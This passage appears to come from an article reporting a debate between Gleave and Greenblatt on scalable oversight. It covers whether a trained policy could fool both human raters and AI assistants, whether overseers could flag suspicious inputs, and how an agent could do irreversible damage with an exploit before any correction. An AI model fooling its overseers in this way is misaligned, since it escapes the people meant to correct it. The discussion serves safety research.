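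The disagreement is sharper for tasks that people cannot judge. A rater can tell that "Thought Process:" is not a solution, but may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large program is sound. Developers hope to handle such cases with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work. If a policy can fool both the person and the assistant, nobody corrects it. Gleave thought the best argument on Greenblatt's side was that these methods must already handle raters who say "I don't know". An overseer might learn to say the same about adversarial inputs and pass them on for closer examination. It would have to recognize that an input is suspicious but not judge it correctly, which Gleave considered hard but probably easier than full robustness.

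They also disagreed about whether repeated rounds of exploitation would change the policy. Greenblatt saw little reason to expect that occasional training on adversarial inputs would affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Gleave thought either outcome was possible, and said he would worry about the overseer even if developers restarted the policy from scratch after every correction.

Correction also has to come before serious harm is done. In a training run, a bad response normally does no harm before a rater sees it, so developers can let the policy fail and learn from the result. An agent acting in the world might find an exploit by reasoning, carry it out once and cause damage that no later update can undo.
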